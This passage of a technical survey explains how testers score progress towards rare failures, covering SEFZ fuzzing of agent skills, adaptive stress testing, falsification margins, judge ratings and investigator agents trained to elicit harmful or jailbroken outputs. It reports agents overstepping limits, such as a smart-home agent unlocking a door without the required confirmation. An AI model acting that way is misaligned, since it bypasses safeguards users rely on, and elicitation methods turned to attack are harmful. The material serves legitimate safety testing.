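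The other plateau is at 2/3. An agent that asks, waits for a clear yes and then deletes has followed the rule exactly, and it earns 2/3. So does an agent that deletes a temporary file of its own, because m_d requires a deletion somewhere in the trace but not one connected to the user's request. A request writer can reach this level by writing "Delete notes.txt." The writer must then get the agent to skip the question, which is the step that makes the behaviour unsafe. The score for that step can only be 2/3 or 1, so the feedback is as binary as it was without milestones.

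A tester could try to divide this last step further, for example by rating how precisely the agent's question names the files it will delete. An agent that asks "Shall I tidy up?" before deleting 30 files is arguably closer to not asking than one that lists each file. But a search that rewards vague questions may only produce vaguer questions. The finer score would then be a *deceptive score*, one whose increase leads the search away from the target failure.

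When a skill has several rules, the reward can also miss progress towards breaking one of them. SEFZ uses the highest ρ across all of a skill's goals as the milestone part of its reward, and adds a smaller term for novelty. A test that produces a correctly confirmed publication therefore gets a milestone score of 2/3 whether or not the agent also came close to an unconfirmed deletion. SEFZ partly compensates by favouring goals whose best score so far is low when it picks the next request to rewrite.

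### What SEFZ found

Li and colleagues collected 13,433 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and kept the 402 that had explicit safety rules, operations that change something, sensitive resources and runnable code. SEFZ found violations in 120 of them, or 29.9%. Because they selected the skills this way, the percentage does not apply to the marketplace as a whole.

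In 26 of the skills, the violations were previously unknown and exploitable. By the time Li and colleagues submitted the paper, maintainers or the platform had confirmed three of these. One was in a smart-home skill that required confirmation before any lock or unlock command. When a user asked to unlock the front door, the agent did so without asking for confirmation. The skill's confirmation step waited for keyboard input, which an agent cannot give, and treated the missing input as success. The skill also had a general command that skipped the check, which the agent used. The platform marked the report as urgent and temporarily hid the skill from the public.

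Failures like this are common once someone tries the right skill. On a sample of 50 skills, the full system needed five rounds on average to reach its first violation. SEFZ stops testing a skill after 15 rounds in a row without a new violation, which is 45 agent sessions. If each session had a 1 in 8,000 chance of failure, 45 sessions would reveal the failure about 0.6% of the time, so the 282 skills without a finding may still contain rare violations. The results show that SEFZ finds violations that occur readily under ordinary requests, but they are weak evidence about the rare failures for which milestones should matter most.

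The 50-skill sample was also used for an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Version | Change | Skills with violations | Rounds to first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SEFZ | None | 17 | 5 |
| Without feedback buffer | The rewriting model no longer sees how earlier rewrites fared | 12 | 6.5 |
| Without bandit | SEFZ picks goals and rewriting methods at random | 11 | 9 |
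| Template rewriting | Fixed paraphrase templates replace the language model | 8 | 14 |

None of these versions replaces the graded reward with a binary one. Li and colleagues write in the introduction that removing "goal-proximity feedback" reduced discoveries by about 29%, which is the drop from 17 to 12. But the version behind that figure removed only the buffer, a running record of earlier rewrites and their scores that the rewriting model uses. The graded reward still trained the bandit and still determined which requests were stored. The ablation therefore does not show how much the milestone score contributes. Li and colleagues would have to run a version in which 1/3 and 2/3 count as 0 and everything else stays the same to measure that.

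The differences in the table are also uncertain. Li and colleagues report no repeated campaigns, and the appendices list only rewriting methods and event labels. Every version ran on the same 50 skills, so the strength of the evidence depends on which skills each version lost. If all 12 skills in the second row were among the 17 in the first, five skills changed, all in the same direction. That would happen by chance 1 time in 16 if each skill were equally likely to change in either direction. If the two lists overlap less, the evidence for the buffer is weaker. The fall from 17 to 8 under template rewriting is the most convincing result, but it concerns the quality of the requests, not the score.

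Another concern is that SEFZ may introduce false paths when it merges the three runs of each request. Li and colleagues describe the merged trace as a conservative over-approximation of what the agent might do. If the merge keeps the runs separate, the trace contains a forbidden path only when one of the runs does. If it treats matching events as the same event, it can create a path that no run took. Suppose that in one run the agent writes a clean-up script immediately after the request but never executes it. In another, the agent asks for confirmation, receives a yes, writes the same script and executes it, which deletes files. Neither run breaks the rule, but the merged trace can contain a path from request to script to deletion with no confirmation on it.

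SEFZ also checks that a confirmation comes before the action in the conversation, which might resolve this case. However, three merged conversations have no single order, and the paper does not explain how the merge handles matching events. The simplest safeguard is to score the merged trace but accept a violation only if a single run contains it.

Even a violation in a single run does not prove that the skill caused it. *SkillSentry* (2026), which presents another tester for agent skills, notes that the agent may do the same thing without the skill, so it compares matched runs with and without the skill. Li and colleagues attribute the violations to the design of the skills but describe no such control. The lock case has an identifiable fault in the skill's code, but an agent that ignores a refusal might do so under any skill.

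### Partial credit from a known solution

SEFZ derives its milestones from a rule. If someone already knows how to reach the goal, the milestones can come from that solution instead. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) evaluates agents on hacking exercises and takes checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining an initial foothold on the machine, from public write-ups. The score is the number of checkpoints the agent completes. This method suits these exercises because each has only one solution path.

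Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, use a worked solution to train a model on long problems. They reward each segment of the model's attempt according to how many more of the solution's intermediate results it reaches. To keep the model from settling for intermediate results, they give full credit to any attempt that reaches the final answer, even by another route. They prove that if some strategy always reaches the answer, the best strategies under this reward are the same as under a pass-or-fail reward. SEFZ's score has a similar property, since a violation always counts as meeting both earlier milestones.

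In their analysis, a binary reward also gives a weaker training signal as the number of steps grows. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), the square root of the chance that every step succeeds. In the running example, this is about 0.011.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length. On the shortest, the binary reward did slightly better, with 68.4% of problems solved against 65.2% for segment-by-segment partial credit. Partial credit did better at twice that length, with 41.5% against 8.4%, and at three times the length, with 19.1% against 9.1%. Results were mixed on real competition problems, where partial credit scored 53.5% on the 2025 AIME, below ordinary GRPO's 56.0%, and 37.9% on another 2025 competition, above GRPO's 35.4%.

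Unlike SEFZ, these experiments compare a graded reward with a binary one, and they support the idea that milestones help more as a task grows longer. But Fu and colleagues had a complete solution for every problem, and a tester looking for an unknown failure does not have one. The nearest equivalent is a recorded failure from an earlier version of the agent, which could supply milestones for testing the next version.

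### How to choose milestones

Every route to the target failure should pass through each milestone, which is hard to ensure. For example, the Coda skill told the agent to publish documents with a particular command and a confirmation flag. The agent tried the command, found that it did not exist, and published the document through a direct web request instead. A milestone that required the documented command to succeed would have missed this violation. It is safer to define a milestone by an effect, such as a file no longer existing, than by the tool that produced it. A plan to delete a file is also a questionable milestone, because an agent can delete the file without writing down a plan.

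The evidence for a milestone also needs to show that the agent reached that particular milestone. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives the example of exporting a document. The recorded command shows that the agent tried to export. Checking the folder shows that a file exists, and only opening the file shows whether its contents are right. Likewise, the office agent's call to the deletion tool does not prove that a file is gone.

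Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) build these precautions into an automatic method in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*. A language model writes a checklist for each task before it sees any run, and every item must quote the task's instructions. A second, different model then marks each item as met, not met or undecidable. It may rely on tool outputs and file contents but not on the agent's claims. When Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence for an item with a plausible but wrong value, the second model changed its verdict from met to not met only 73.5% of the time.

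Checklist scores predict success only moderately. Given a random successful run and a random failed run, the checklist scores the successful one higher about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. A single overall rating by the same judge does so 62% of the time, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. Asking the same five questions about every task did no better than the overall rating, which suggests that milestones should be specific to the task. On a benchmark of software repairs, 58 of 74 pairs of successful and failed runs received identical scores, mostly because what separated them did not appear in the logs. A tester can expect similar ties wherever the last step to failure is missing from the log.

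Adding milestones can lower or raise the number of tests needed. If the three stages of the running example became six equally likely ones, each would have a chance of about 1 in 4.5. With q = 1, the average number of tests would fall from 60 to 27. With q = 0.5 for every stage, it would rise from 140 to about 280, because a rewrite could lose more stages. Ecoffet and colleagues faced a similar choice when they grouped game screens into cells for their archive. A separate cell for every screen made the search inefficient, and a single cell for all screens prevented exploration. For comparison, *OS-Themis* (2026), which judges agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses an average of about seven milestones per task, covering roughly a third of the agents' steps.

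Before relying on a milestone, a tester can check whether reaching it makes the next step more likely. Fu and colleagues do this for their scoring model by giving the trained model longer and longer openings of a known solution. If the score measures progress, the success rate should rise with it. They used this test to choose between instructions for the scoring model, and scores from the better version had a rank correlation of 0.856 with the success rate, compared with 0.768 for a standard scoring prompt. In a search for rare failures, the tester may have no successes to count, but can still rerun requests that reached one milestone and requests that did not, and compare how often each group reaches the next.

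## Scoring a simulated test by its distance from failure

Many tests get the same milestone score. If the target failure depends on a number, such as the distance between two aircraft, a search can break these ties by measuring how close each test came to that failure.

### Branch distance and the flag problem

Suppose a program has a fault that appears only when the condition `x == 4217` is true, where x is an integer input from 0 to 9,999. A random value triggers the fault 1 time in 10,000, and a binary signal is 0 for every other value. To get a graded signal instead, software testers add a line to the program that records x at the condition, then compute the *branch distance* |x − 4217|, which measures how far x was from making the condition true.

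A simple search can use this number. It changes x by 1, doubles the step while the distance keeps falling, and resets the step to 1 when the distance rises. Starting from x = 5,000, where the distance is 783, it reaches 4,217 after 26 more tests.

That search fails if the programmer stores the result of the comparison, with `flag = (x == 4217)`, and the program later checks `if flag`. The flag holds only true or false, so the distance at the later check is 0 for one input and 1 for the other 9,999, which form a plateau. Testers call this the flag problem. A common remedy is to rewrite a copy of the program so that the tool measures the distance where the program sets the flag. This requires the source code, so it does not work on a black box.

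Directed fuzzing, a later form of the idea, measures distance along the structure of the program. AFLGo, a fuzzer from 2017, calculates in advance how many calls and jumps separate each part of a program from a chosen line, such as one a developer has just changed. It averages this number over the parts that a test executed and mutates tests with a low average more often. But the number of jumps does not reflect how hard each one is. Two tests that reach `x == 4217` with `x = 0` and `x = 4216` can have the same distance in AFLGo. Other test generators therefore count the branches still to pass and add the branch distance d in the form d/(d + 1). This is always below 1, so passing a branch is worth more than any amount of progress towards it.

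### The reward in adaptive stress testing

In a simulator, the distance from failure can be a physical distance. *Adaptive stress testing*, the method behind Koren and colleagues' crosswalk example, looks for the most likely path to a failure. In that example, a solver controls a pedestrian and the errors in a car's sensors. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) define the method's reward as three cases in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*.

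| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The test has reached the target failure | 0 |
| The test has ended without it | −α − β f(s) |
| The test is still running | log p(a) |

Here a is the solver's action at one time step, p(a) is the probability of that action in real use, and s is the state of the simulator. The function f(s) measures how far that state is from a failure, and the tester chooses the constants α and β.

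If the steps are independent, the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm in the per-step term turns that product into a sum. The path with the highest total is then also the most probable one. (Koren and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, which would favour unlikely events if taken literally, but their explanation shows that they mean the opposite.)

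The penalty α has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than no failure. If α were 50 and the only path to a collision had a log-probability of −80, the solver would score higher by avoiding the collision.

The remaining term, β f(s), guides the search before it finds its first failure. Koren and colleagues call it optional. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used it in the crosswalk scenario with α = 10,000, β = 1,000 and f(s) equal to the distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the test. A test that ends with them 8 m apart gets a final reward of −18,000, and one that ends with them 2 m apart gets −12,000. Without the distance term, both would get −10,000.

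The per-step penalties are tiny by comparison. In this scenario the solver sets six numbers per pedestrian at each step, and a typical action under the pedestrian model carries a penalty of about 1.2. Over 100 steps that adds up to about 120, the same as the penalty for 12 cm of distance. The solver therefore optimizes almost entirely for closeness until it finds a collision, and likelihood matters only after that.

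This score could mislead a search because it uses the distance at the end of the test. If the car passes within half a metre of the pedestrian and then drives on for 20 m, the test gets about the same score as one in which the two never came close. Using the smallest distance reached during the test would avoid this.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues also replace log p(a) with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far an action lies from the expected one in standard deviations, allowing for several dimensions. A single disturbance with M = 9 gets a penalty of 2.3, while nine disturbances with M = 1 get a total penalty of 6.2, so the reward steers the solver toward the single violent one. But the paper models actions with a normal distribution, whose log-probability falls by M²/2. Under that distribution, the penalty would be 40.5 for the violent disturbance and 4.5 for the nine mild ones together.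 The path with the highest reward is therefore not always the most likely one.

Both solvers found collisions by exploiting the car's driving model, which ignored pedestrians who had not yet stepped into the road.

### Experiments with aircraft

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The target failure was a near mid-air collision, usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each test simulated an encounter between two aircraft, both carrying the system. The initial positions and speeds came from a statistical model of radar data, and the solver controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction.

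The solver used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends more simulations on branches that have led to high rewards. If an encounter ended without a near collision, the final reward was minus the *miss distance*, the smallest distance between the two aircraft. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, the search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction, so following it sent that pilot's aircraft back towards the other. For the remaining 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

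In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues gave tree search and random simulation equal computing time on the same kind of encounter. Random simulation found no near collisions at any of the time limits they tried. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the miss distance contributed, because they never ran the search without it. They expect a suitable miss distance to speed up a search greatly, but don't measure the effect. A later variant, described in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), doesn't use distances.

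The miss distance is also an imperfect measure of how close a test came to a near collision. An aircraft that passes 150 feet directly above another has a miss distance of 150 feet and would have to be 50 feet lower to count as a near collision. One that passes 510 feet to the side and 50 feet above has a miss distance of about 512 feet, but would have to be only 10 feet closer horizontally. The score ranks the first test as much closer to failure.

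Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, looked for faults in software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path. A test was a route from San Francisco to Los Angeles with randomly placed waypoints and winds. It counted as a failure if the length that the software gave for a turn differed by more than a threshold h from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. The miss distance was

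d = 100 log(h / largest difference on the route),

which is 0 at the threshold and negative beyond it. They chose the factor of 100 so that the likelihood of a route would not drown out its distance from failure. Each method ran 5,000 tests.

| Method | Failures | First failure at test |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method, which refits its sampling to the best tests so far | 24 | 249 |
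| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The number of failures is impressive, but it is little evidence of how well the method finds a first failure. Random simulation's five failures suggest a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and at that rate it would produce a failure within 61 tests about 6% of the time by luck. For roughly the first 500 tests, the tree search behaved much like random simulation, which led Moss and colleagues to describe their miss distance as a noisy measure of the true distance. After that, the search exploited what it had found, and they warn that some of its failures differ only slightly from one another. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, but adaptive stress testing also found failures that the other methods missed, including some in which the waypoints were merely close together.

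Their reward also shows how a bonus for failures can conflict with a distance score. A test without a failure received log p − d, and a failure received 100 times that amount. The multiplication raises the reward only when log p − d is positive. A mild failure with d = −5 and log p = −200 would receive −19,500, while a test without a failure, with d = 400 and the same likelihood, would receive −600. This probably did little harm because the failures were severe, with d averaging −923 over all 5,000 tests.

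When a test is scored by its distance from failure only at the end, the search can take detours. Julian and colleagues tried to steer a simulated taxiing aircraft off its taxiway by slightly altering its camera images. They counted a deviation of more than 10 m from the centre line as a failure. When each pixel could change by up to 3.5% of the brightness range, constantly pushing the aircraft left did not cause a failure. The search found a way to fail by turning the aircraft right first and then swinging it sharply left over the edge. A score that rewarded movement to the left at every step would have discouraged the initial right turn.

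The quality of the candidate actions mattered as well as the score. In the same experiment, a mathematical verification tool computed the image change that would affect the steering most. When Julian and colleagues instead used the best of 5,000 random changes, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m from the centre line.

### Requirements as signed margins

Falsification tools automatically convert a requirement such as "speed stays below 120 for the first 30 seconds" into a signed distance from failure, called *robustness*. It is positive if the test met the requirement and negative if the test violated it. In this example, robustness is the smallest value of 120 − speed over the 30 seconds. A car that peaks at 100 has a robustness of 20, one that peaks at 118 has 2, and one that peaks at 125 has −5. The search tries to lower robustness below zero.

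If a requirement has two conditions that must both hold, its robustness is the smaller of their margins, because breaking either one is a failure. If only one needs to hold, the robustness is the larger margin.

These rules cause trouble when the quantities have different scales. Suppose the requirement is "speed below 120 and engine speed below 4,500", and a test reaches a speed of 100 and an engine speed of 2,500. Its margin is

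min(120 − 100, 4,500 − 2,500) = min(20, 2,000) = 20.

If the next test raises the engine speed to 4,400 and leaves the car's speed at 100, the margin is still 20, even though the engine speed has moved from 2,000 revolutions per minute below its limit to 100 below. If the test also lowers the car's speed to 95, the score gets worse. Which quantity the search pursues depends on the units. With engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute, the margins for the original test become 20 and 2, and the score hides progress on the car's speed instead. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls this the scale problem.

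Normalising the margins, for example by dividing each by its limit, removes the dependence on units but not the masking. The margins of the original test become 20/120, or about 0.17, and 2,000/4,500, or about 0.44, so engine speed still has no effect on the score until it exceeds 3,750. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed way of combining the margins would solve the problem.

They avoid combining them. Their search treats the two conditions as the arms of a multi-armed bandit and works on one at a time, using only that condition's margin. The reward for an arm is its *hill-climbing gain*,

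(largest margin so far − latest margin) / largest margin so far.

Suppose work on engine speed has reduced its margin from 2,000 to 1,000, a gain of 0.5, and work on the car's speed has reduced its margin from 20 to 18, a gain of 0.1. The bandit then chooses engine speed more often but still sometimes chooses the car's speed. The gain is a proportion, so changing the units does not affect it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The search controlled the throttle and brake, and the requirement set limits on speed and engine speed. They multiplied the speed and its limit by various factors, which changes the numbers but not the car's behaviour. The table shows the average number of successes in 30 trials for Breach, an established falsification tool, and two versions of the bandit method.

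| Factor applied to speed | Breach | Bandit versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 27.8 and 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.4 and 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 28.4 and 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.6 and 28.0 |

At a factor of 0.01, the margin for speed is almost always the smaller one, so Breach works on speed and nearly always succeeds. At 1,000, it works only on engine speed and nearly always fails. Speed was apparently the easier limit to break. Masking can therefore help a search when it hides the limit that is harder to break, but a tester rarely knows in advance which limit that is.

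According to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements are conditional, such as "if engine speed is above 4,000, speed must be above 20". A test violates this requirement only when engine speed is high and speed is low at the same moment, but the score reflects only the larger of the two margins. For such requirements, their method measures the margin for one of these conditions only at moments when the test already meets the other, so it has nothing to measure if no test ever does.

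The results for this form were less decisive. On a conditional requirement about the fuel mixture, Breach's average fell from 14.4 successes in 30 to 4.8 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the measured deviation by 1,000. One bandit version stayed between 15.0 and 17.8 at every scaling factor. The other ranged from 10.8 to 16.4 and was sometimes worse than Breach.

### Learning a score from weaker agents

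The office agent's rule is also conditional: if it deletes a file, it must have asked first. But neither part has a natural unit, so there is no obvious way to measure how close an agent came to not asking.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learn a score for such cases from agents that fail more often. Their *failure predictor* is a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions alone. A distance scores a test after it has run, but the predictor can compare many possible tests beforehand, which saves time when tests are slow.

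A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples for training the predictor. One agent that Uesato and colleagues studied, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 runs. They therefore trained the predictor on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. They also gave the predictor the stage of training, so that it could distinguish falls caused by difficult starting conditions from falls caused by the agent's lack of skill.

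Each round of the search draws a new set of realistic starting conditions and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, until the agent fails. The search chooses from these sets because the predictor may be wrong about the input with the highest possible prediction.

They tested five agents in each of two tasks, the humanoid and a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls. The table gives median results. The times with the predictor include training it, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid.

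| Task | Average runs to a failure, random | Average runs, with predictor | Time, random | Time, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | about 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | about 76 minutes |

A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure for the humanoid. It found none for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but could still fall in others.

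These figures don't include what it took to produce the training records, which the developers already had. An outside tester would have to obtain them or run weaker agents to create new ones.

The predictor can rank the tests correctly even if it gets the failure rate wrong. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g depends on the starting conditions x and h on the agent θ. A predictor that learns g from weak agents but gets h wrong will misstate every risk by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the running example, if an older version of the office agent deleted without asking once in 80 requests, 8,000 tests of that version would provide about 100 failures to learn from, compared with one from the current version.

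This works only if both versions tend to fail on the same requests. Uesato and colleagues call this their key assumption and acknowledge that the approach is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the weaker agents' failures. The older office agent might skip the question because it misunderstands vague requests, while the current one skips it only when a tool cannot display a prompt. A tester using the predictor would then try vague requests, which the current agent handles safely.

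## Grading language-model responses by ratings and likelihoods

A chatbot's response is text, so it has no miss distance. Testers instead have another model rate the response, or they calculate how likely the system under test was to give the response they are looking for.

### Ratings by a judge model

A judge model is a language model that reads a transcript and scores it against written instructions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses a judge model. Given a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a person's delusions, the tool writes test scenarios, simulates the user and the tools in each, and has the judge rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appears. It mainly reports the *elicitation rate*, which is the share of conversations that the judge rates 7 or higher, but it can also report the average rating.

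Bloom measures how common a behaviour is, and its ratings do not influence later scenarios. If a search used the same ratings as a reward, it would matter whether it used the rate or the average. Suppose a search runs three requests five times each, with these invented ratings.

| Request | Ratings | Rated 7 or higher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 | 1.2 |
| B | 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 | 0 of 5 | 5.4 |
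| C | 1, 1, 1, 10, 1 | 1 of 5 | 2.8 |

The threshold discards the difference between A and B, so a search that used the elicitation rate would rank them equally. The average separates them, but it also ranks B above C, although only C has produced a failure. The search can avoid this conflict by recording C as a finding and using averages only to choose which request to rewrite next.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) suggests that the same loss of signal below a threshold may explain results from a toy experiment that trained a model to propose bad two-token answers to one prompt.

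But a finer scale does not guarantee that scores will vary. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write prompts that get another to give dangerous instructions. Their judge scored answers from 0 to 100 but was instructed to give no credit for general discussion or for merely not refusing. Nearly every early prompt led to a refusal and a score of 0, so the scale was initially as uninformative as a pass-or-fail signal.

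### When a 5 is nearer to failure than a 2

The average rating helps guide a search only if rewriting a request rated 5 leads to the target failure more often than rewriting one rated 2, and a judge's scale does not ensure this.

Suppose a judge rates how willing the office agent seemed to delete files without asking. In one run, the agent moves old files into a folder and never mentions deletion, which earns a 2. In another, it writes that it could delete the files but needs the user's approval, which earns a 5. But the second agent applied the approval rule, and further rewrites of its request in the same direction may make it apply the rule every time. The first might have deleted the files without asking if it had no folder to put them in. As with milestones, the tester can rewrite a sample of requests at each rating and count how often the results get worse.

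Bloom provides some indirect evidence. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that ratings varied little when a scenario's average was very low or very high, and a lot when it was in the middle. The low variation at the ends is partly arithmetic, since five ratings can average 1 only if all of them are 1. The variation in the middle is more informative because five ratings of 5 would also have averaged 5. Many mid-range scenarios evidently produced a mix of high and low ratings, so rerunning one is an easy way to look for a failure, although this does not show that a single run rated 5 is close to a failure.

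To compare the judge with people, Gupta and colleagues also rated 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models rate the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (1 means the two rankings are identical), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they say probably helped the models.

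A correlation of 0.86 is high, but it may overstate how useful the judge would be in a search. With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues also chose transcripts from across the scale, and a 2 is easier to rank against a 9 than against a 3. In a search for a rare failure, most ratings are low, and the judge has to rank those transcripts against each other. When Gupta and colleagues grouped the ratings into low, medium and high, Opus 4.1 and the human raters agreed most on the low and high groups. That agreement is enough for a threshold at 7, but a search also depends on the middle of the scale.

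A judge can also rate the same transcript differently each time. Gupta and colleagues had judges rate each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed their ratings. GPT-5's ratings varied much more, especially for transcripts with higher average ratings, the ones a search would keep.

If repeated ratings of the same transcript have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and two transcripts truly differ by 1 point, one rating of each puts them in the right order about 68% of the time. Averaging five ratings of each raises this to about 85%. Noise also inflates the top rating when a search keeps the best of many tests. If 200 transcripts all have a true score of 2, the highest rating among them will be about 6 on average. Rating the top few again before storing them removes most of these errors, but it cannot correct a judge that consistently credits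 false findings.

A judge is also unsuitable for some failures. Gupta and colleagues recommend Bloom for subjective behaviours such as flattery and bias, but advise against it for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether an agent completed a task. Bloom simulates the tools, so it can show that the office agent tried to delete a file without asking, but no real file can be deleted.

### The likelihood of a target response

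The other substitute for a distance comes from the way a language model writes. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and picks one. As with the steps of a path in adaptive stress testing, the logarithms of these probabilities add up to that of a whole response y to a prompt x:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

A tester can give the model the prompt followed by y and read off the probability of each token, without waiting for the model to write y.

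Suppose one prompt leads to the target response with probability 10⁻⁹ and another with probability 10⁻⁵. If a tester draws 100 samples from each, the chance of seeing any failure is 1 in 10 million for the first prompt and 1 in 1,000 for the second, so the tester will almost certainly see none. The log-likelihoods of the target response are −20.7 and −11.5, so the tester can use them to rank the prompts immediately. With sampling alone, the tester would need about 300,000 samples from the second prompt for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues use probabilities of this kind to forecast failures in deployment, but a search only has to rank the prompts.

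An agent's tool calls are text too. Suppose a deletion command consists of five tokens, and the office agent gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.05, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole command is their product, 10⁻⁵. Most of the improbability comes from the first token, where the agent would have to start a command instead of a question. Once it has started, the probability that it completes the command is 0.01.

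This could help with the plateau in SEFZ's score, where every agent that asks and then deletes gets 2/3. The tester can go back to the point in each trace where the agent began its question and calculate the probability that it would have issued the deletion command instead. One request might give a probability of 10⁻³ and another 10⁻⁷, although the agent asked both times. The method works less well if the agent first writes out its reasoning. After a sentence such as "I must ask before deleting," the command is unlikely whatever the request was. Before the reasoning starts, the agent is not yet choosing between asking and deleting.

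A likelihood also measures only one wording of the failure. Suppose request A leads to the chosen deletion command with probability 10⁻⁵ and to any other unconfirmed deletion with probability 10⁻⁵. Request B leads to the chosen command with probability 10⁻⁹ but to a slightly different command with probability 10⁻³. The likelihood of the chosen command is 10,000 times higher for A, even though the agent fails 50 times as often on B.

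### Training an investigator on likelihoods

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, used likelihoods to train a model that writes tests. This model, the *investigator*, receives a target response y and writes a prompt x that should lead the system under test to produce it. Training tries to maximise the average of

log p(y | x) − β₁ log π(x | y) + β₂ log p(x),

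where π is the investigator, p is the system under test, and β₁ and β₂ are constants. The log p(y | x) term is the likelihood of the target response. The β₁ term rewards variety, because a prompt that the investigator writes often has a high π(x | y) and loses reward. The β₂ term favours natural language over strings of gibberish, which other methods often find.

Training has three stages. In the first, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues run the system under test on a large set of ordinary texts or user queries, save each prompt with its response, and fine-tune the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. This teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right topic, but they rarely produce the exact response.

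The next stage is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. The investigator writes several prompts for the same target response, and in each pair the preferred prompt is the one that makes that response more likely. DPO needs only a ranking of the two prompts. Likelihood can rank them even when neither has ever produced the target, whereas a binary signal would score them as a tie.

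Investigators trained this way tended to settle on a single trick, often asking the model to repeat the target text. The last stage, based on an optimisation method called Frank–Wolfe, therefore trains a new investigator with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log π_old(x | y),

where π_old combines the investigators from earlier rounds. Prompts that they would readily have written now lose reward, so the new investigator has to find another approach. The final system is a mixture of all the rounds.

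The table gives success rates against Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with up to 25 candidate prompts for each target.

| Target | After learning to work backwards | After DPO | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentences | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests the model should refuse | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| False beliefs presented as true | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Signs of personality disorders | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

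The increase is very large for exact sentences, where the likelihood measures precisely what the tester wants. That result has limited value for safety, though, because repeating an ugly sentence on request reveals little about a model. For harmful requests, the target was an agreeable opening to the answer. A model can follow such an opening with something harmless, so Li, Chowdhury and colleagues added a judge to the reward. The improvement in that row is therefore not due to likelihood alone. They also note that the grader used for the final count gives some false positives.

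For the two broader kinds of behaviour, training on graded rewards added only two to five percentage points. Most of these targets could already be reached in 25 attempts, so there was little room for improvement, and the results provide little evidence about rare failures. None of the experiments includes an investigator trained on a binary reward.

In an early comparison, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues tested a judge's score alone against a method that also uses likelihoods. The tester described the desired behaviour in words, and the score was the log-probability that the judge gave to the desired verdict, which is finer than a yes or no. Optimising prompts directly on this score produced an average of −1.13, no better than the investigator achieved before DPO. The researchers then trained one model to write responses that the judge would accept and another to find prompts that make those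 responses likely. The average rose to −0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50% instead of 32%. The judge's score seems to have been easier to improve by changing the response directly than by changing the prompt that leads to it.

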